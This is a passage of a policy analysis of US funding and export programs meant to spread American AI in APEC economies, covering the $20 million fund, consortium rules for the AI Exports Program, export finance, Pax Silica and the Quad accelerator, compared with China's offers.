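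The administration could answer that a smaller system is enough for a smaller number of projects with a clear American interest. FAIIA and AI-ACES partly support this, since two bureaus designed AI programs and opened them to competition within about a year of USAID's closure. But supervising a project is harder than writing the notice for it. Under a cooperative agreement, someone in the department has to read the quarterly reports, approve the work plans and spot when a training course is useless. A few people could do this for one $4 million grant. It would be harder for a $20 million fund spread over many economies, unless the department hired a contractor to manage it.

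The cuts probably did their most lasting damage to trust. A ministry that lost an American project halfway through in 2025 will reasonably ask what happens to its new AI system if Washington withdraws support again, and the termination clause in the new agreements will not reassure it.

### What $20 million buys

The United States has not said how many economies will share the fund, or for how long. As an illustration, if ten economies shared the $20 million equally over three years, the usual length of these grants, each would receive about $667,000 a year. If 25 percent of that went to overhead, meaning the general costs of running the implementing organization, $500,000 would be left for the project. Overhead could be lower, because organizations that have never negotiated a rate with the government may charge FAIIA 15 percent of most direct costs, which would leave about $580,000.

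This would be a normal budget for a current State Department AI project. If AI-ACES spends $5 million in three countries over three years, each gets about $556,000 a year before overhead. The 2024 project's $3 million, spread across 12 to 24 countries, comes to only $42,000 to $83,000 per country a year, enough for some workshops and flights to UN meetings.

With $500,000 a year, the health ministry could have an experienced foreign adviser for perhaps $250,000, including housing and travel. Another $100,000 might pay for local courses for 100 officials and radiologists. The last $150,000 could fund a trial of the X-ray software in a few hospitals, including cloud services and doctors to label the test images. These prices are guesses, and training costs vary especially widely. Grantable's *FY 2026 Young Southeast Asian Leaders Initiative (YSEALI) Academic Fellows Program* describes a US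 government program that has $4.3 million for about 185 students and recent graduates, or roughly $23,000 each, a rate at which the ministry's entire $500,000 would train 21 people.

The money would not buy a data center. Building one costs roughly $10 million per megawatt, without the chips, so the entire $20 million would pay for about two megawatts. The stalled project in Kenya was supposed to have a thousand. A single server with eight leading AI chips costs several hundred thousand dollars, which could use up most of an economy's share for the year even before the cost of electricity or a technician.

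The fund could have more influence through advice than through its purchases. An adviser who helps a ministry write its rules for buying cloud services may affect contracts worth hundreds of times the adviser's salary. But if the fund works like FAIIA, the adviser's employer will have to report how many deals went to American companies. That could bias the advice, so the ministry would be wise to get a second opinion before signing a deal.

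## The American AI Exports Program: how packages are put together and sold

The American AI Exports Program is meant to organize companies' offers to foreign buyers, such as a health ministry that an adviser has persuaded to buy American AI. Companies form groups, which the Commerce Department calls consortia, and apply to have their full-stack packages promoted abroad. The department helps the groups it selects to sell their packages, but it does not subsidize them or guarantee them customers.

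### From the executive order to the call for proposals

President Trump ordered the program on 23 July 2025. His order calls for each proposal to cover the five technical layers, name target countries or regional blocs, explain who would build, own and operate the data centers, and list the federal help the companies want. The secretary of commerce chooses the packages after consulting the Departments of State, War (formerly Defense) and Energy and the White House science office. An interagency group chaired by the secretary of state is responsible for mobilizing federal finance for the selected packages. The State Department is therefore involved in both this program and the grants that prepare countries to use AI.

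When Michael Kratsios made his offer to APEC's ministers in Incheon that August, the program had no packages to sell yet. He told them that it "is fielding proposals" from American industry, but the Commerce Department did not invite any until almost eight months later. The speech is more useful as a set of promises to compare with the later rules. He offered data privacy, technical customization, and sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own data and systems.

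The department began writing the rules in October 2025 by asking the public 28 questions in *American AI Exports Program* (2025), published by its export promotion agency, the International Trade Administration. The questions covered whether some countries should have priority, what role foreign governments should play in forming consortia, and whether a country or company could earn "trusted partner" status. Potential foreign buyers could also respond. The department later extended the deadline by two weeks, to 13 December. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, was among those that replied.

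Foreign governments got little from the call for proposals, which was open from 1 April to 30 June 2026. It listed no priority countries, offered no trusted-partner status, and gave buyers' governments no formal role in designing the packages. Kratsios had promised customization, but the companies would do most of it, presumably after a buyer had shown interest.

### Who can form a consortium

An American cloud company that wanted to sell hospital AI in Thailand and the Philippines, both APEC members, would have to follow the rules in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A "pre-set" consortium is one that exists before any particular deal. It doesn't need a buyer, a joint company or a minimum number of members, but it must include the largest supplier, by value, in each layer.

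The cloud company would be the "anchor member", which submits the proposal and speaks for the group. An anchor must have its main place of business in the United States and no foreign parent. It must also affirm that it has sold products or services internationally and can manage delivery in several countries. A hospital would probably welcome this requirement, since it does not want to be a supplier's first foreign customer, but it prevents many young companies from being anchors. Winter-Levy and Tawil argued in June 2026 that pre-set consortia put smaller companies at a disadvantage, even though those companies' specialized products may be exactly what a market needs. Smaller companies can still join one or more consortia as ordinary members if they can interest an anchor in their products.

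Foreign companies can also join. In the hospital package, a South Korean firm could supply the software that flags suspicious X-rays, and an Australian one could label the images. Companies from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China and Russia, and companies they majority-own cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners. A Thai installer with a Chinese majority owner would therefore be excluded.

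The Commerce Department makes an exception for National Champion Enterprises, its term for foreign companies that supply the largest share of the hardware layer or provide the AI models. American companies normally fill these roles. The department allows the exception case by case, and only in the company's home country. A Thai telecom company could be the main infrastructure supplier in a package for Thailand, for example, but the consortium would need a different arrangement for the Philippines. This is the closest the rules come to the sovereignty that Kratsios promised, because a local company could own the machines that hold the patients' records. The department still has to find that the company's participation advances the US national interest.

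### What the package must contain

The consortium must cover all five layers, even if its customers want only one or two. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, the program's official page, describes the layers in plain terms. The call for proposals sets a different ownership rule for some of them.

| Layer | What it includes | Main rule on origin |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Data centers, cooling, chips, servers, storage and networking, along with cloud services | The consortium should aim for 51 percent US content by value and must disclose anything from a supplier in a country of concern |
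| Data | Tools to collect, clean, manage and label data | No supplier from a country of concern |
| Models | Large general models or specialized ones | The owner must be at least 51 percent American, with an easier rule for open-weight models |
| Security | Protection for the models, data and machines | No supplier from a country of concern |
| Applications | The final product, such as X-ray software | No supplier from a country of concern |

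The 51 percent threshold for hardware is flexible. If a consortium reaches it through reasonable efforts, its hardware is presumed to be American enough, though selection is not guaranteed. If it falls short, the department may ask for changes. One passage of the notice lists the threshold among the requirements, with case-by-case exceptions, but a later one says that missing it does not automatically disqualify a proposal.

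This leniency makes practical sense because a rigid rule might have excluded the products the program is meant to sell. The department counts value from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts and assembly. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, so a rack of servers from a well-known American brand could fall below 51 percent.

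The rules for models are stricter. A closed model must belong to a company that is at least 51 percent American. An open-weight model can come from a country such as France, as long as a qualifying American company deploys, adapts and supports it. But the department will not accept an open-weight model from a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek, even if it runs on American servers and no data leaves the hospital. An application company that has built its product on a Chinese model would have to rebuild it on an eligible model to take part.

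The proposal must also include a business plan, a description of the security measures, a list of possible export control problems and a statement of how the package serves American interests. It must identify the foreign competition in each target market. Letters from interested buyers and plans for training local staff are optional.

### How officials choose

The proposal goes to a Commerce office called the National AI Center, which the department has since renamed the National SI Center. Staff there first check that it is complete. The department then reviews it with State, War, Energy and the White House science office, and the secretary of commerce decides whether it is in the national interest. They consider four things:

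- whether the proposal follows the program's rules
- how far it could advance the goals of the executive order
- its risks to national security, including who might end up using the technology
- its cybersecurity

The Commerce Department does not assign points to its four factors, and it can weigh them differently for each proposal and market. Scoring is more transparent at FAIIA, the State Department's grant program, where a panel scores applicants out of 100. Winter-Levy and Tawil complained that Commerce outlined the four factors in fewer than 70 words and never defined the national interest. Companies therefore had to guess which markets officials cared about.

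The department's one hint about its preferences was in the call for proposals, which favored markets with demonstrated demand, where American officials could influence a buyer choosing between American technology and a Chinese or other rival product. After applications closed, the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) promised to review every one under the published criteria, which is a weak answer to the complaint that those criteria were vague. A better defense is that the program has less need to rank its applicants than a grant program does. FAIIA can have only one winner, while the Commerce Department can select any number of packages and awards no money when it selects them. A rejected consortium can revise its proposal and try again.

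None of the four factors directly concerns how well the products work, although the department calls the selected packages "vetted". Officials could approve the hospital package without knowing whether the X-ray software finds tumors in Thai patients. A foreign ministry should therefore treat the American endorsement as a check on ownership and security, and run its own trial.

### What selection brings

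Selected packages go on a "menu" that American officials show to foreign governments and companies. The International Trade Administration has staff in 80 markets, according to its *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). A commercial officer in Bangkok could set up a meeting between the consortium and the health ministry, present the consortium at an event or advocate for its bid.

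The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits this kind of advocacy with $383 billion of deals since January 2025, more than five times the total for the same period under President Biden. That figure covers every industry and includes any deal that a company won with the government's support, whether or not the support made a difference, so it is weak evidence of what advocacy would do for AI.

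The consortium can also get priority when it applies for export licenses, so its applications are considered sooner, though approval is not guaranteed. This priority became more valuable in Southeast Asia on 19 November 2026, when the new chip rule took effect. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, all APEC members, as well as to Brazil. The bureau sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted from these countries.

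The bureau made an exception for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States, provided they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company could send chips to its own data center in Thailand without this license, while a Thai telecom company buying the same chips would need one. This makes American ownership of the data center the easier choice, though a government might want local ownership for the sake of sovereignty. Priority review would probably help most with packages in which a local company owns the data center.

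Finally, the department can refer the consortium to federal lenders. Under the call for proposals, which sets the terms, a consortium gets priority for a referral, and the lender then applies its usual legal and financial standards. Other official descriptions of this benefit are stronger. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) said selected proposals would receive support such as loans and guarantees, and the program's website offers "priority access to federal financing".

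Under the same notice, selected companies will receive at least one of the benefits, when officials think it serves the national interest. One consortium might get a trade mission and a loan referral, while another gets a place at an exhibition. Selection does not guarantee a license, a loan, advocacy in any particular case or a buyer. The department may also support a rival American company for the same contract.

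### Loans and guarantees are not grants

Three agencies would provide most of the federal finance. *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS, quotes the White House plan to involve all three. The Export-Import Bank lends to foreign buyers of American goods and services, or guarantees commercial banks' loans to them. The Development Finance Corporation supports private projects, mainly in developing countries, by lending, guaranteeing loans, buying a share of a project or insuring it against political risks such as expropriation. The Trade and Development Agency pays for technical assistance and feasibility studies.

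Only the last of these resembles the State Department's grants. If a grant provides the health ministry with an adviser or a training course and the project fails, the ministry has lost time but owes nothing. The ministry or the company running the project must repay a loan with interest, whether or not the AI turns out to be useful.

When the government guarantees a loan, it pays nothing at first. Suppose a Thai hospital company wants to borrow $100 million for American servers and software, and a commercial bank would charge it 9 percent interest over ten years. If the Export-Import Bank promises to repay the commercial bank if the company defaults, the rate might fall to 6 percent. (Both rates are invented for the example.) The yearly payment would drop from about $15.6 million to about $13.6 million. Before any fee for the guarantee, the buyer would save roughly $20 million over the life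 of the loan, as much as the entire fund that Mace described.

The government can afford to lend far more than it gives because most borrowers repay. If an agency expects to lose 5 cents on each dollar it lends, $20 million set aside for losses would support $400 million of loans. Export finance can therefore pay for a data center, while a typical State Department grant pays for advice.

Debt is a poor way to pay for some kinds of AI, though. A public hospital earns baht or pesos, so a dollar loan becomes more expensive to repay if the local currency falls. AI chips also age quickly, and after five or six years the hospital might want new ones while still paying for the old ones. A ministry that is unsure how much computing power it needs would usually do better to rent it from a cloud service and borrow later, if at all.

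### The fear of lock-in

Buyers may worry more about being locked in than about price. Winter-Levy and Tawil see a full package as useful to Washington partly because a customer who takes every layer is less likely to switch to a Chinese supplier. That difficulty of switching also makes the package risky for the customer. They also warn that packages with the US government's name on them would help politicians who want national control of AI make their case. In their example, France put its national health data on Microsoft's cloud, faced years of controversy over possible American access to the data, and eventually moved to a French supplier.

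American officials reply that nobody has to buy the whole package. A ministry can buy the X-ray application without the servers. Kratsios still promises sovereignty, and in April 2026 he spoke of "a trusted, sovereign AI stack". But in the same statement he talked about "cementing America's position as the indispensable engine" of AI. A cautious minister could reasonably ask how a country can have sovereignty over its AI if it depends on the United States to supply it.

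The right to buy single layers helps only if the layers work with other suppliers' products. If the X-ray software runs only on the anchor's cloud, the ministry has to buy that cloud too, even if the layers are offered separately. Before signing, the ministry would want to see the software run on a different cloud and get a written right to take its data elsewhere in a standard format, neither of which the call for proposals requires.

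### Results by early December 2026

Companies submitted 78 applications by the deadline. David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times the number expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that the Commerce and State Departments had too few staff for their growing work in commercial diplomacy.

The reviews took longer than planned. The department had hoped to check each application within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days. On that schedule, even applications that arrived on the last day would have had decisions by about 20 September, but the department announced the first selections on 16 November. The number of applications and the shortage of staff may both have contributed to the delay.

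The department chose 33 consortia, or 42 percent of those that applied, and more may follow. By then it had renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, in line with its new term for AI. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) reported that 19 companies lead the 33 consortia, with several leading more than one. The lead companies include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake.

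This supports the criticism that the format favors large companies, but it does not prove that officials favored them. The rules already excluded anchors without international experience, and large companies find partners more easily. The list also includes smaller companies. Armada, a San Francisco company that sells what it calls sovereign AI infrastructure, leads a consortium (Armada, 2026).

*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one such package, from the business software company Salesforce. The package runs on the company's own cloud architecture, uses its subsidiary Informatica to manage data, and combines Salesforce's models with those of other developers. Customers would use it through Agentforce, a platform for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Salesforce already supports government work in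 more than 30 countries, so it may not need much help from the Commerce Department to find customers.

Winter-Levy and Tawil had raised this problem before the selections. The first project the government marketed under the program was an AI data center in South Korea, an APEC member with a strong technology industry and long-standing American suppliers, so the deal might well have happened anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil wanted officials to ask each company what was blocking a sale and how the program would remove the obstacle. But they acknowledged that deals that cannot happen without government help are also the most likely to fail commercially.

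The department has since adopted a format they preferred. On 30 November it was due to open applications for "on-demand" consortia, which form around a single foreign opportunity and supply only the layers the customer wants. If a hospital in Manila needs X-ray software and somewhere to run it, two companies could apply together without finding partners for the other layers. This should help smaller firms and make it easier to tell whether a real buyer exists. It may not solve the problem of deals that would have happened anyway, since a company that already has a buyer is best placed to apply.

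No contract for any of the 33 packages is publicly known, in an APEC economy or elsewhere. This is not yet a sign of failure, because the department had announced the packages less than three weeks earlier, and governments take months or years to buy systems of this size. The program's results so far are applications and selections, which measure sellers' interest. Buyers' interest will be clearer from the number who sign contracts in 2027.

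The largest deals can proceed by other routes. In late November the department agreed with Qatar's government to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Qatar is not in APEC, and the announcement does not present the deal as a sale of one of the 33 packages. A rich government that wants chips in bulk mainly needs permission to buy them, which it can negotiate directly with Washington. A menu of packages seems more useful to buyers with smaller budgets and few engineers, such as health ministries in Southeast Asia.

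### Where the $20 million fund could fit

Those buyers are also the least ready to use what the program offers. The Commerce Department organizes and selects sellers without requiring them to have a customer or a training plan. It does not do preparatory work such as digitizing a hospital's X-rays or writing the hospital's rules on patient data. A grant could pay for some of that work, so the $20 million fund could plausibly help prepare governments in the region to buy the program's packages.

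This is an inference, as no American official has publicly described the fund in those terms. The best support for it is the State Department's FAIIA, which is meant to lead partner countries toward American AI, partly through the exports program. If Mace's fund works similarly, its advisers would help a ministry decide what it needs, and the Commerce Department's officers would introduce companies that could supply it. The Trade and Development Agency might then pay for a feasibility study, and the Export-Import Bank might finance the purchase.

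The arrangement would work better for the ministry if it started with the ministry's needs. Winter-Levy and Tawil suggested that American agencies turn a foreign partner's demands into a concrete document, invite American companies to respond, and let the partner choose among them. A grant-funded adviser could help write that document. By early December 2026, however, sellers had 33 packages ready to show, while the fund had no known awards, so a ministry may well hear the sales pitch before anyone has helped it work out what to buy.

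## Other American funds for AI in the region and how the $20 million compares

Three larger American commitments from 2026 are easy to confuse with the $20 million fund. The State Department has offered $200 million for smartphones and $250 million for supply chains, and the United States and three other countries have together promised more than $85 million for access to AI. No official has linked any of this money to APEC, and much of it would not help a health ministry use AI.

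### Edge AI: cheap phones with American software

The State Department announced its Edge AI package on Thursday 19 February 2026, the day after Mace's briefing on the $20 million came out. It opened a competition for up to $200 million of foreign assistance to spread secure, affordable smartphones across the Indo-Pacific, according to Lokmat Times' *US State Dept launches Edge AI Package for Indo-Pacific* (2026). ("Edge" is the industry's term for computing on or near the user's own device rather than in a distant data center.)

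The US$200 million is for mobile network operators and phone makers, which would use it to sell cheap but capable handsets in some partner countries. The phones should run "trusted" American operating systems such as Android and iOS, according to The Star's *Washington offers US$200 million to boost the American smartphone industry in Indo-Pacific* (2026). This may not change much, because Android already runs on most phones in the region, including those of Chinese brands such as Xiaomi. The condition would mainly exclude Huawei's own system, and the department would need further conditions to keep Chinese hardware out.

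The department first asked companies for statements of interest, which normally come before full proposals, and limited the offer to what MeriTalk's *State Dept advances full stack AI exports with 200M Indo Pacific fund* calls "designated Indo-Pacific markets". Counterpoint Research's *Will the US $200M Edge AI Package have impact on Smartphone segment* lists several open questions, including how the department will choose its partners, what the phones must be able to do and who will distribute them.

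Even $200 million is a modest sum for phones. At a hypothetical subsidy of $50 each, it would cover four million handsets, and Indonesia alone has more than 280 million people. A nurse in a district clinic might use a subsidized phone to translate for a patient or look up a dose, but a hospital would still need X-ray software and someone to run it. No award from the package is known.

### Pax Silica: a fund for supply chains

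Pax Silica, which began in December 2025, is the State Department's program for working with partner economies on the AI supply chain, from mines to data centers. Edge AI has the Pax Silica label, but the program also has its own fund.

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, described an early version of the fund on 23 March 2026. He said the United States planned to put $250 million into an investment consortium with partners such as Japan's SoftBank and the state investors Temasek, from Singapore, and Mubadala, from Abu Dhabi. Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026) mentions as much as $1 trillion for the consortium, which is the total its members manage rather than an amount they have promised to spend on projects.

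Three days later the department announced that it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate $250 million" of foreign assistance to a Pax Silica Fund, as quoted in Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. The fund is to support infrastructure, manufacturing, and the mining and processing of critical minerals. In the Council on Foreign Relations' record of a discussion, *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance*, Helberg called the fund a way to "leverage public dollars", meaning that a small public contribution should attract much more private money. The fund could eventually make chips easier to get, but mines don't help a ministry choose or run an AI system.

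The US State Department has since offered up to $50 million through the fund for a project that does involve using AI. *The State Department Just Put $50 Million of Foreign Assistance* (2026), a post on the vendor blog Granted, dates the announcement to a Pax Silica summit on 25 and 26 June. That is consistent with an official listing that the department last updated on 30 June. The department publicized the project again on 12 August, eight days before applications closed.

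The project's purpose is to track cargo. In its notice, the US State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), the department asks for a system that customs officers in Panama would try first. Suppose a company ships a crate of AI servers through a Panamanian port:

1. The system collects the security filings and cargo manifest, and AI checks them for anomalies.
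2. At an inspection point early in the journey, AI compares X-ray images and photographs of the crate with what the shipper declared. A crate that is too dense or holds too many items would stand out.
3. A shipper whose goods pass can join a register of trusted companies, and customs officers let its cargo through a "Fast Lane".
4. A cryptographically signed log records each step, so that nobody can quietly alter the crate's history.

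The department presents this project as an alternative to a competitor's "insecure national transportation and logistics platform", almost certainly China's state-backed system, LOGINK. American companies, nonprofits and universities could apply for one to three cooperative agreements of about two years. After that, the department wants someone other than the US government to pay. Panama's customs service would adopt AI from an American supplier, so this is partly an adoption project, but Panama is not in APEC.

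If the pilot succeeds, the department will choose more economies from a list of 21 that includes both members of Pax Silica and countries the department hopes will join. Eight of the 21 are in APEC: Australia, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Viet Nam.

### The Quad accelerator

The foreign ministers of the Quad (the United States, Australia, India and Japan) met in Atlanta on 31 October 2026 and announced the Quad SI Accelerator. SI, or "Super Intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI, which the other governments evidently did not want to adopt. A footnote in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders' Summit Joint Press Release* (2026) defines it as artificial intelligence in Australia, India and Japan.

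The leaders endorsed the accelerator in Manila on 17 November. They intend it to coordinate and fund access to "trusted" AI, its deployment, and technical assistance across the Indo-Pacific. Of the three commitments, this is the closest to the $20 million fund, and it could plausibly pay for an adviser or a hospital trial. But a Japanese or Indian supplier might qualify as "trusted", whereas Mace described his fund as being for American AI.

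The figure of more than $85 million is less firm than the headlines suggested. Trump told reporters in Manila that the group was spending that much, according to *Trump pushes AI with Quad leaders amid China rivalry* (2026), but the leaders gave no amount in their joint text. The figure comes from the Atlanta meeting, where the ministers said they intended to provide more than $85 million in technical and financial assistance, "including through" the accelerator. *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans* (Jha, 2026) noted that they did not say how much each country would pay or how they would distribute the money. The accelerator has no separate budget, and the plan has no project list or schedule, according to EconoTimes' *Quad Leaders Back AI Accelerator Linked to More Than $85 Million Aid* (2026).

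The Quad's record is a reason for caution. *Meeting the moment*, from the United States Studies Centre, a research center in Sydney, reports on a discussion whose participants agreed that the group had struggled to deliver on many of its announcements. They wanted it to focus on fewer priorities.

### The sums side by side

| Commitment | Amount | Date | Instrument | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
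|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fund Mace described | $20 million | 2025, according to Mace | Unknown | Adoption of American AI in APEC economies | Announced, no known award |
| Edge AI package | Up to $200 million | 19 February 2026 | Foreign assistance, by competition | Cheap smartphones with American operating systems | Announced, no known award |
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million | 26 March 2026 | Foreign assistance alongside private and state investors | Minerals, infrastructure and manufacturing | Announced as an intention |
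| Pax Silica AI Assistance Project | Up to $50 million, through the fund above | June 2026 | One to three cooperative agreements | Tracking of AI-related cargo, first in Panama | Applications closed 20 August, no known award |
| Quad plan, including the accelerator | More than $85 million from four countries | 31 October 2026, endorsed by leaders 17 November | Technical and financial assistance | Access to trusted AI in the Indo-Pacific | Announced as an intention |

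The amounts add up to $555 million, leaving out the $50 million cargo project because it draws on the Pax Silica Fund, which is already counted. That total includes the Quad's $85 million, some of which will presumably come from Australia, India and Japan.

Edge AI seems unlikely to share money with the Pax Silica Fund, although the department presents both as parts of Pax Silica. The department announced Edge AI five weeks before the fund, and phones do not fit the fund's stated purposes. The United States could also count the $20 million fund toward its share of the Quad plan. Governments often include existing programs in joint pledges, and nobody has said that the $85 million is all new.

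The fund is much smaller than the $250 million for mines and factories, but those cost far more than advice. The Quad plan is a better comparison. If the four countries paid equal shares, the American share would be about $21 million, almost the same as the fund. The actual split is unknown, but $20 million may be a fairly normal American contribution to helping a region use AI.

### Announced, appropriated and awarded money

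The government can announce funding before Congress appropriates the money or anyone receives it. The cargo project has the clearest source of funding, because its notice names the International Technology Security and Innovation Fund, which Congress created in the CHIPS Act of 2022, a law to support chip manufacturing. But the department describes the $50 million as "pending availability of funds". In its August announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, the department said that it "seeks to commit" the money, working with Congress.

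The news site Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. It also found no recipient for the cargo project as of 17 November, although the department had hoped to start work on 30 September. The site's *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) notes that failing to find an award in public records does not prove that none was made.

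In the official listing, the US State Department expects to make three awards of $1 million to $50 million each, but puts the total expected funding at $0. The zero may mean only that the field was left blank. The department told applicants that the full $50 million covered both the Panama pilot and the later expansion, which suggests that it had a budget in mind.

Applicants also asked about fairness, because the winner could gain power over other companies' trade. For example, if a logistics firm built the system, its software might decide whether a rival's cargo qualified for the fast lane. In the US State Department's *Questions and Answers* (2026), officials replied that applicants must disclose such interests, including those of their parent companies and partners. Any safeguards would go into the terms of the award. This is a reasonable start, but the safeguards have not been written,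 so an excluded shipper cannot judge them yet.

Another applicant asked whether the department had an unstated preference for a particular cloud provider, AI platform or earlier partner. Officials answered that they would follow the published criteria "fairly and objectively". They were more direct in denying that they had given any prospective applicant material guidance that was not public. Reviewers must certify that they have no conflict of interest.

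The Senate Appropriations Committee called for a State Department strategy that covers Pax Silica in a statement accompanying its fiscal 2027 spending bill. Bureaucracy Times cautions that this requirement has not yet been enacted and that a broad strategy might not name recipients. A short public list of awards, amounts and host countries would be more useful, and could also cover the $20 million fund.

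### APEC or a group without China

Neither Pax Silica nor the Quad includes China, and the United States was active in both during APEC leaders' week in Shenzhen. On 15 November, ten countries endorsed a Pax Silica declaration in San Francisco. Two days later, Trump promoted the Quad accelerator in Manila, saying he wanted AI to be "dominated by nations that share our values and our common interests". The United States is not known to have made a comparable promise about AI in Shenzhen that week.

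Avoiding a Chinese veto only partly explains the appeal of the smaller groups, because the United States can spend its own money in an APEC economy without China's consent. The groups can also take on work that APEC, with China as a member, almost certainly could not. Pax Silica's members plan working groups on AI adoption and on protecting technology, and the Quad's foreign ministers plan to look for weak points in the supply of chips and AI hardware. Much of this work concerns dependence on China. The groups also let the United States share the cost with other members.

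The drawback is a narrower membership. Besides the United States, only four APEC members endorsed the San Francisco declaration: Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. All four are rich and already have good access to American technology. Even the longer list for the cargo project leaves out twelve APEC members: Brunei, Canada, Chile, China, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Papua New Guinea, Peru, Russia and Thailand.

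Some of them could still benefit from the other programs. The Quad countries want to help the wider Indo-Pacific, so Malaysia, Thailand and Papua New Guinea may well qualify for the accelerator and perhaps for Edge AI. Chile, Mexico and Peru probably would not, because American officials do not normally count Latin America as part of the Indo-Pacific. The $20 million fund might be the only one of these offers open to a Peruvian ministry, if Peru counts as a partner economy.

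APEC also makes it easier for a government to accept American help without appearing to take sides. In Atlanta, Secretary of State Marco Rubio tried to present the Quad as similarly neutral, saying that it "is not an anti-China or anti-anybody coalition" (*Japan, 3 Others Pledge 85 M. Dlrs for Indo-Pacific AI Access*, 2026), but Trump's remarks in Manila made that harder to believe.

In the Philippines, joining an American-led group has already become a domestic issue. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that tens of thousands of people have protested against Pax Silica over a planned technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. A training course or a hospital trial would be unlikely to provoke similar protests, since it takes up no land and need not involve joining a bloc. For governments that want to keep working with both the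 United States and China, a small fund attached to APEC may therefore be easier to accept than a larger one from a group without China.

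## China's offer and the AI agreements of APEC's members

China has also promised APEC $20 million. President Xi Jinping announced the money, which is meant to support "APEC practical cooperation", at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Xi announces measures to consistently support Asia-Pacific cooperation* (2026).

### Two pledges of $20 million

The sums are equal, but they pay for different things. Mace described money for American AI, while China's offer is for practical cooperation, which can mean almost anything APEC does. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *2026APEC东道主成果清单* (2026), a list of 75 results from China's year as host, has 54 entries under practical cooperation. They range from smart tourism to forest products and healthy aging, and only five have AI in their titles. Nobody has promised to divide the $20 million in the same proportions, but if it were,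 AI would get about $1.9 million.

It is fairer to compare China's pledge with the other sum that Mace mentioned in February, the $10 million for APEC projects, which is half as large. Even this comparison is rough, because neither government has explained who will manage its money or over how many years it will be spent. If China pays into APEC's accounts, the other members will have some say over the projects, but if it spends the money through its own institutions, it can choose them alone, as the United States did with US-SEGA.

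There is no good evidence that China chose its $20 million figure to match the American one, and a host might choose such a round number anyway. *Xi charts new blueprint for Asia-Pacific development at APEC meeting in Shenzhen* (Li and Sun, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, presented Xi's speech and pledges as a plan for the next decade and beyond, though $20 million is a small sum for a plan of that length.

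### Centers and training

China's more specific offer on AI is a set of new institutions. The Foreign Ministry's list includes:

- a China–APEC center for digital technology
- a Chinese center for cooperation on moving data across borders
- an Asia-Pacific platform for innovation with digital and AI tools
- an Asia-Pacific center to help small and medium-sized companies use AI
- an APEC task force on AI and energy

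The ministry describes all of these as established, but Xinhua reported on the same day that China "will" set up institutions for digital technology, data flows and small companies. Some of them may therefore not be operating yet. The ministry gives no budget for any of them, so nobody can yet compare their funding with the $20 million fund.

The centers will probably provide mostly training. At the senior officials' meeting in Dalian in August, China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, asked APEC to pay particular attention to developing economies and to do more capacity building, the diplomatic term for training people and strengthening institutions, Shenzhen Government Online reported. A small Thai company that writes hospital software might send its engineers to the center for small firms. The health ministry that wants to use AI to read X-rays would have to find out whether any of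 the centers will work with a government.

Chinese state media describe this help as a gift to the region. In China Daily's *APEC role in AI cooperation draws praise* (2026), experts commended China for providing "significant public goods" for AI development. In economics, a public good is something everyone can use without leaving less for others. A downloadable AI model nearly fits this definition, but a course with 40 places does not. The praise is weak evidence because the Chinese state owns China Daily.

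### Models, cloud services and equipment

Chinese technology also reaches APEC economies without a government program, often combined with technology from elsewhere. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) describes a chatbot on AI Class ASEAN, a learning platform that the ASEAN Foundation in Jakarta runs with support from Google's charitable arm. The chatbot uses SEA-LION, a family of open-source models that AI Singapore developed for Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore built the family's flagship model on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

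A learner in Bangkok may thus use a Singaporean model on an Indonesian platform with American support. The model might also contain Chinese parameters, but this is uncertain because SEA-LION has several models and Xinhua does not identify the one in the chatbot. Projects like this are awkward for the US government, which excludes Chinese open-weight models from its export packages. If the $20 million fund had the same rule, it could pay for the platform's training courses but perhaps not for its best local-language model.

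China gets influence from Qwen rather than direct income, because AI Singapore can use it without buying anything from Alibaba. Alibaba and Huawei earn money by renting out computing power from data centers in several APEC economies, including Thailand and Indonesia, and Huawei also sells servers and telecom equipment. Their sales should be compared with those of Microsoft, Amazon and Google in the same markets rather than with the $20 million, because customers pay for these services, whereas the US fund gives grants.

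### Xi's proposed AI organization

Xi's most ambitious proposal is a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. He called for it in his closing remarks at Gyeongju in November 2025, according to Business Recorder (2025). The Chinese government had first proposed it that July at a conference in Shanghai, three days after Trump signed his order on exporting American AI.

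Trump had already left Gyeongju and China was about to take over as APEC host, so Xi could present his country as the steadier partner.

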